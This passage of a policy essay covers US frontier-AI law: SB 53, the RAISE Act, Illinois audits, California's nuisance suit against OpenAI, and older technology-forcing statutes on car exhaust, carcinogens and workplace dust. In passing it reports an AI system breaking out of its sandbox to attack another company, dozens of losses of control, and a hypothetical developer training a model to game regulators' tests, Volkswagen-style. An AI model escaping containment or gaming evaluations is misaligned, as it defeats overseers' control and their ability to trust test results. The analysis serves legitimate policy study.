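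Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In New York, the governor signs the original text and the legislature passes the agreed changes the following year, so the record can be confusing. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, still describes an enacted law that prohibits dangerous deployments.

The amendments replaced the ban with duties modelled on SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a think tank, welcomed the result because it spares companies from having to follow different rules in different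 states. But matching SB 53 meant that New York gave up its own rule against releasing a model that is too dangerous.

### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model but drops the minimum cost. The fullest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main duties.

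1. The developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks and reviews it at least once a year.
2. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, it publishes a transparency report on the model's abilities, its limits and the results of safety assessments.
3. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
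4. It reports critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The first duty has the most legal force because the statute requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework (text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, 2025). A voluntary policy becomes a legal obligation once the company posts it.

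Suppose a developer promises not to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until two outside laboratories have tested its safeguards, then releases it after only one test. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million and has to prove only what the company promised and what it did. The state doesn't have to estimate a probability or show that the model was dangerous. But if both laboratories find that the safeguards fail, the developer can still release the model without breaking that promise, because it promised only to have the safeguards tested.

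A vaguer promise, such as one to "take appropriate steps to address unacceptable risks", binds a company even less because it contains almost nothing to breach. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, but the developer sets them. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change. A careful developer that makes precise commitments therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one that keeps its commitments vague.

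The published frameworks partly confirm this worry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks but that they had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority for decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grading is not neutral, but readers can check these gaps in the documents.

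SB 53 still refers to care, but only as an observation in the legislature's findings. The passage, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), states that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. It does not impose this as a duty, as SB 1047 had.

### The first year of SB 53

The Hugging Face breach was the largest test so far. Pho reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it results in death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

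Wiener has a good case on reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, or if their controls critically failed, and the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An AI system that breaks out of its sandbox and attacks another company arguably meets those conditions. It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, because its prohibition on release did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation. The state would have had to argue that the evaluation or the developer's cybersecurity was unreasonable.

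In August OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes its proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security. This would be a process duty that OpenAI was already adopting.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends the basic design of SB 53. When a technology changes this fast, early rules may entrench the wrong methods, and late ones leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by having companies disclose what they do and letting officials check it. After a year, Singer and colleagues want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

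So far, SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

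### What an auditor would check

SB 1047 would have required an independent audit every year from 2026, but Wiener dropped that requirement from SB 53. Illinois has since adopted it in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Annual audits begin there in 2028. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, describes the Illinois requirement as the first of its kind in the United States and the third part of a coordinated set, after California's transparency rules and New York's oversight office.

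The Illinois auditor examines a developer's safety practices and can establish whether the company ran the tests it promised, kept the records and gave the responsible managers real authority. This closes part of the gap in SB 53, because a company can no longer assume that nobody will check. But an audit cannot strengthen a weak plan. If the plan requires little, the auditor can truthfully report that the company followed it.

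SB 1047's auditors would have had a harder job, because they would have had to assess compliance with all of section 22603, including its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That would have required judging the model itself. Accountants can check records, but few people in 2024 could have made that judgement with confidence.

Two other California bills concern the auditors and certifiers of AI systems. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conduct and conflicts of interest. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models as safe, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. A certifying body could set real limits on results,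 such as a maximum jailbreak rate. But it could also set easy limits to attract customers, and victims would then find it harder to sue over a model that had met them.

### Liability after the harm is done

Even without an AI statute, a victim can recover damages under ordinary negligence law by showing that a developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused an injury. SB 1047 would have let the state apply much the same test before anyone was hurt.

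Product liability comes closer to a duty of result, because it depends on whether the product was defective, not on how hard its maker tried to make it safe. In some California cases, once the victim has shown that a product's design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. An AI developer would then need to show more than the hours it spent red-teaming. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, although the Florida judge in the Character Technologies case let product claims over a chatbot app go forward in 2025.

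These duties work badly for catastrophic misuse. The victim has to trace the attack to a particular model, and the developer will argue that the criminal is to blame. That defence fails only if the crime was foreseeable. The victim also cannot recover more than the company can pay.

At least eight states are already suing OpenAI over harm that its chatbot allegedly did to users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026, is closer to the old argument over SB 1047. He claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops models. The second claim is another way to use a company's public promises against it in court.

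The nuisance claim requires weighing risks against benefits, much as negligence does. California argues that unsafe testing benefits society too little to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people online, as IBTimes UK explains in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is an appeal to common practice, which under Hand's reasoning in the tugboat case can help OpenAI's defense but does not excuse the company.

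Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The orders he seeks would matter much more, since a judge could make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

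### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that discourages state regulation and sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. In it he claims that 50 different regimes would hold back innovation, especially at start-ups, according to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, and SB 53 took effect on schedule.

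Opponents also have a constitutional argument. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that bills like those in California and New York risk imposing costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh their local benefits, which the Constitution's Commerce Clause can forbid. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The argument was stronger against a state ban on release, which could have kept a model from the whole country, than it is against a duty to publish documents. The Supreme Court also made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states.

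The complaint that state laws form a patchwork has weakened too, now that Illinois and New York have copied California's definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government opposes state rules. Congress could still override the state laws by statute, and developers may care most about how broadly it does so. A statute that displaced only the safety-plan requirements would leave suits like Bonta's standing. If it also displaced state negligence and nuisance law, it would remove the remaining state-law penalty for developers who carefully follow their plans but release a dangerous model.

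## Older laws that demanded results industry could not yet deliver

AI developers often object that nobody knows how to meet outcome duties. US law has no general rule excusing a company for that reason. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut pollution by more than they knew how to, which they eventually did. A 1958 ban on food additives that cause cancer had no exception for trivial risks, and courts enforced it against products that were almost harmless. The Supreme Court interpreted a third statute, on workplace safety, as requiring only what employers could achieve.

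### The 1970 limits on car exhaust

Before 1970, federal exhaust limits had to match existing technology, so carmakers had little reason to improve it. According to *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (Leventhal, 1973), a federal appeals court judgment, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for allegedly conspiring to delay emission controls.

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits for 1975 cars at least 90 per cent below those for 1970 models. New cars could emit at most 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) per mile, and had to stay within those limits for 50,000 miles. Congress meant to "force the state of the art", an approach now called technology-forcing. But it also let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits for a year if the companies had tried in good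 faith to meet them, the technology was unavailable and a delay was essential to the public interest.

Five companies asked for the delay, and the EPA refused. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met the limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles. The agency relied on a prediction instead:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's cars, the EPA used a factor of about 0.8, which means that a car gets cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked for an independent study, used 2.5. For a car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA would predict 0.24 grams and a pass, while the Academy would predict 0.75 grams and a clear failure.

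The court sent the case back to the EPA. Judge Harold Leventhal accepted that the agency could count on technology still in development, but held that it had to show its prediction was reliable. He also compared the harm that a wrong decision could do. A year's delay would add little pollution, because 1974 models already had to be much cleaner than cars without emission controls. If the EPA refused the delay and the technology then failed, the agency could in theory shut down the industry, but nobody believed it would, because roughly one American job in seven depended on making cars.

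Leventhal expected the agency to relax the limits at the last minute instead, which would hurt whichever company had made the most progress. Emission controls made cars slower and harder to drive. A company that had prepared for the strict limits would have to compete with cars that were faster and easier to drive because they were built to the relaxed limits.

In April 1973 the EPA granted the delay and set interim limits. From the 1975 model year, most new cars sold in the United States had catalytic converters, which use precious metals to help turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the metals, so the EPA also had to make sure drivers could buy nearly lead-free petrol. Congress and the agency postponed the full limits several more times. The hydrocarbon limit finally took effect with 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit with 1981 models, five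 and six years late.

Volkswagen later passed the US emissions test without meeting the standard. Its engineers could not get a new diesel engine for the American market to meet the limit for nitrogen oxides, so they wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The company sold them for years before researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of some on the road with portable instruments and found the difference. The EPA made the case public in 2015, and in 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties.

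### The ban on additives that cause cancer

The Delaney Clause of 1958 prohibits any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colour additives in 1960. Neither clause sets a permitted dose. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary at the time, told Congress that no one could say how to establish a safe dose of a substance that causes cancer.

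The clause's wording stayed the same, but its effect grew as science improved. *Public Citizen v. Young* (Williams, 1987), another appeals court judgment, repeats a cosmetics trade group's count of four known human carcinogens in 1958. By 1978, the group counted 37, along with more than 500 substances known to cause cancer in animals.

Chemists also got better at finding traces. In 1962 Congress made an exception for carcinogenic drugs given to farm animals because, as the Justice Department explains, such drugs may leave no detectable residue in the meat. The legal limit therefore depended on how small a residue a test could detect. If meat contains one part per billion of a drug, a test that detects only ten parts per billion or more will miss the residue, but a more sensitive test could find it and make the meat illegal.

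The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to exempt trivial risks by approving two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had used both dyes for life at the assumed rates, Orange No. 17 would have caused at most about 0.01 cases of cancer and Red No. 19 at most about 27.

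The court ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". Judge Stephen Williams agreed that both risks were trivial but found that Congress had deliberately left no room for an exception. He thought Congress might have done so because the public was very afraid of cancer, legislators thought colours had little value, and Congress could change the law if it proved a mistake. He also pointed out that the rule could make people less safe. Because the clause covered only cancer, a manufacturer might replace a dye that had a one-in-20-million risk of cancer with one that had a one-in-10-million risk of some other serious harm.

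Five years later, another appeals court applied the clause to pesticides in *Les v. Reilly* (Schroeder, 1992). The EPA had allowed residues of four carcinogenic pesticides in processed foods such as raisins and tomato products because it considered the risk negligible, which GAO reports generally meant a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or less. Judge Mary Schroeder held that the clause applied "regardless of the degree of risk involved".

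Oddly, a carcinogenic residue could be legal on a raw tomato but illegal in tomato paste if processing concentrated it above the limit for the raw fruit. The EPA cited a study suggesting that this concentration had little to do with the risk of cancer, but the court said that only Congress could change the law. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might be banned as a result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, and the agency's former head, William Reilly, warned that farmers might switch to more harmful ones.

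In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. The new standard was a "reasonable certainty" that no harm would result from a person's total exposure to the pesticide, with extra protection for children. Regulators could once again consider the size of a risk. The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, though through a mechanism that the agency said does not occur in humans.

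### "Safe" and "feasible" at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the Labor Department to set standards for toxic substances that protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". The department's safety agency, OSHA, assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1, the lowest level it thought industry could achieve.

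The change would have required about $266 million of equipment and reduced exposure for some 35,000 workers. An industry witness calculated that it would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected the estimate but did not make one of its own.

The Supreme Court struck down the limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (Stevens, 1980). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group of justices who agreed on the reasons. He held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA had to find that the existing risk was significant before it could tighten a standard.

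Stevens did not set a numerical threshold for significant risk. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour. OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. The decision delayed the benzene limit until 1987, when OSHA made the missing findings and again adopted 1 part per million.

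A year later, in *American Textile Mfrs. Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (Brennan, 1981), the Court interpreted the word "feasible" in a case about cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, or brown lung. About one in 12 current and former cotton mill workers had the most disabling form of the disease. The textile industry argued that OSHA had to show that the benefits of its new dust limits justified the costs. The majority disagreed, holding that "feasible" means "capable of being done" and that Congress had already decided to put workers' health before cost.

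OSHA had adjusted the limits to what each part of the industry could do. It allowed 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air in yarn manufacturing and 750 in weaving, where engineering controls might not work even with massive spending. It rejected a union proposal of 100 micrograms because the industry lacked the technology to meet it. Some mills had already reached 200, and employers had four years to comply. Even so, OSHA expected 13 per cent of yarn workers to develop at least a mild form of the disease.

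Under the two decisions, the regulator applying this statute must first find a significant risk, and may then require employers to reduce it as far as they can, even if the cost exceeds the benefit. A company cannot escape the requirement by proving that it would go bankrupt. In Brennan, the court accepted OSHA's conclusion that the rule was feasible because the industry as a whole would survive, although some weaker firms might close.

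### When a demand for results can work

The car and cotton dust rules reduced harm partly because inspectors could measure the result, in grams of carbon monoxide and micrograms of dust. These measurements were also closely related to the harm, since OSHA had data showing that byssinosis became more common in direct proportion to the dust in the air. No comparable data link a model's refusal rate to the number of attacks.

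Both rules demanded large improvements and left some of the harm in place. They also built on technology that worked at least some of the time. A few mills already met the dust limit, and carmakers had prototypes of the catalytic converter. AI safeguards are similar in that some developers' already hold up far better than others'.

Deadlines were easier to move for cars than they would be for AI. The 1970 Act gave carmakers about four years' notice, and they could keep selling older designs while they worked. A frontier model may be out of date before a one-year extension ends. But a regulator could credibly threaten to withdraw a single model, whereas the threat to close the car industry was never credible. Leventhal's worry about the leading company also applies to AI. If a regulator demands very strict safeguards and relaxes them just before the deadline, the developer that complied early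 will have a model that refuses more harmless requests than its rivals' do.

Researchers discovered Volkswagen's cheating because they could drive the cars outside the official test. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by training its model to refuse the regulator's test questions and little else. Secret questions and unannounced tests on the public version would expose this.

The largest difference is that AI safeguards face adversaries. A catalytic converter that removes 90 per cent of carbon monoxide under realistic driving conditions will keep removing about that much until it wears. But if a filter blocks 90 per cent of known jailbreaks, attackers can switch to the other 10 per cent and tell others which ones work. The harm might then fall by much less than 90 per cent, and the filter's measured success rate could drop within days of the test. A rule for AI therefore has to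 require continued measurement after release, preferably of the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak.

### An impossible condition works as a ban

A demand for guardrails nobody can circumvent, as officials reportedly made for Fable 5, can act as a ban if no developer can meet it. The Delaney Clause had this effect on Orange No. 17. Once the dye had caused cancer in animals, its makers could not engineer a way to comply, so the clause took it off the market. Senator Peter Dominick, who helped to rewrite the workplace safety bill, warned that a literal duty to remove every risk could "close every business in this nation", and Congress kept the word "feasible" to prevent that.

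A legislature may enact such a ban, and the courts will probably enforce it if the wording is clear, as they did for dyes and pesticides. They are less willing to read a ban into vague language. Stevens thought it unreasonable to assume, without a clear mandate, that Congress had given OSHA such sweeping power over industry. An agency that relied on a general statute to demand perfect AI safeguards would face the same objection.

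Whether a ban is justified depends on how much harm it prevents and how much benefit people lose. The Senate report on the 1970 workplace bill mentioned betanaphthylamine, a chemical so toxic that any exposure was likely to cause bladder cancer. If an employer cannot prevent exposure to such a chemical despite its best efforts, workers are better off if nobody uses it.

The case for banning an AI model on the same basis is that one successful misuse could kill thousands of people, while users who lose the model can go back to an older one. Flemming's argument about carcinogens applies too, since no one can say how many jailbreaks of a very dangerous model are safe. A regulator also has reason to distrust developers who say better safeguards are impossible. Carmakers said something similar about cleaner exhaust, and the threat of strict limits helped bring catalytic converters into ordinary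 cars within a few years.

However, a condition that nobody can meet gives developers no reason to improve. A company that reduced successful attacks from one in ten to one in a million would still be in breach, and might sensibly spend its money on something else. The ban could also increase harm if users switched to models with weaker safeguards, as Reilly feared farmers would switch to worse pesticides.

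The case against a ban is stronger for most cyber misuse, because defenders would lose a great deal and attackers often have alternatives. A ban is easier to justify for a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, if no other available model could do so and its developer had no reliable way to block that help. Even then, a ban would also take the model away from people who use it to write essays or fix bugs. Removing the dangerous knowledge or restricting who may use the model, where those measures work, would prevent much of the same harm and take less away from legitimate users. A government should therefore have to explain why those measures are not enough before it imposes a condition that no developer can meet.
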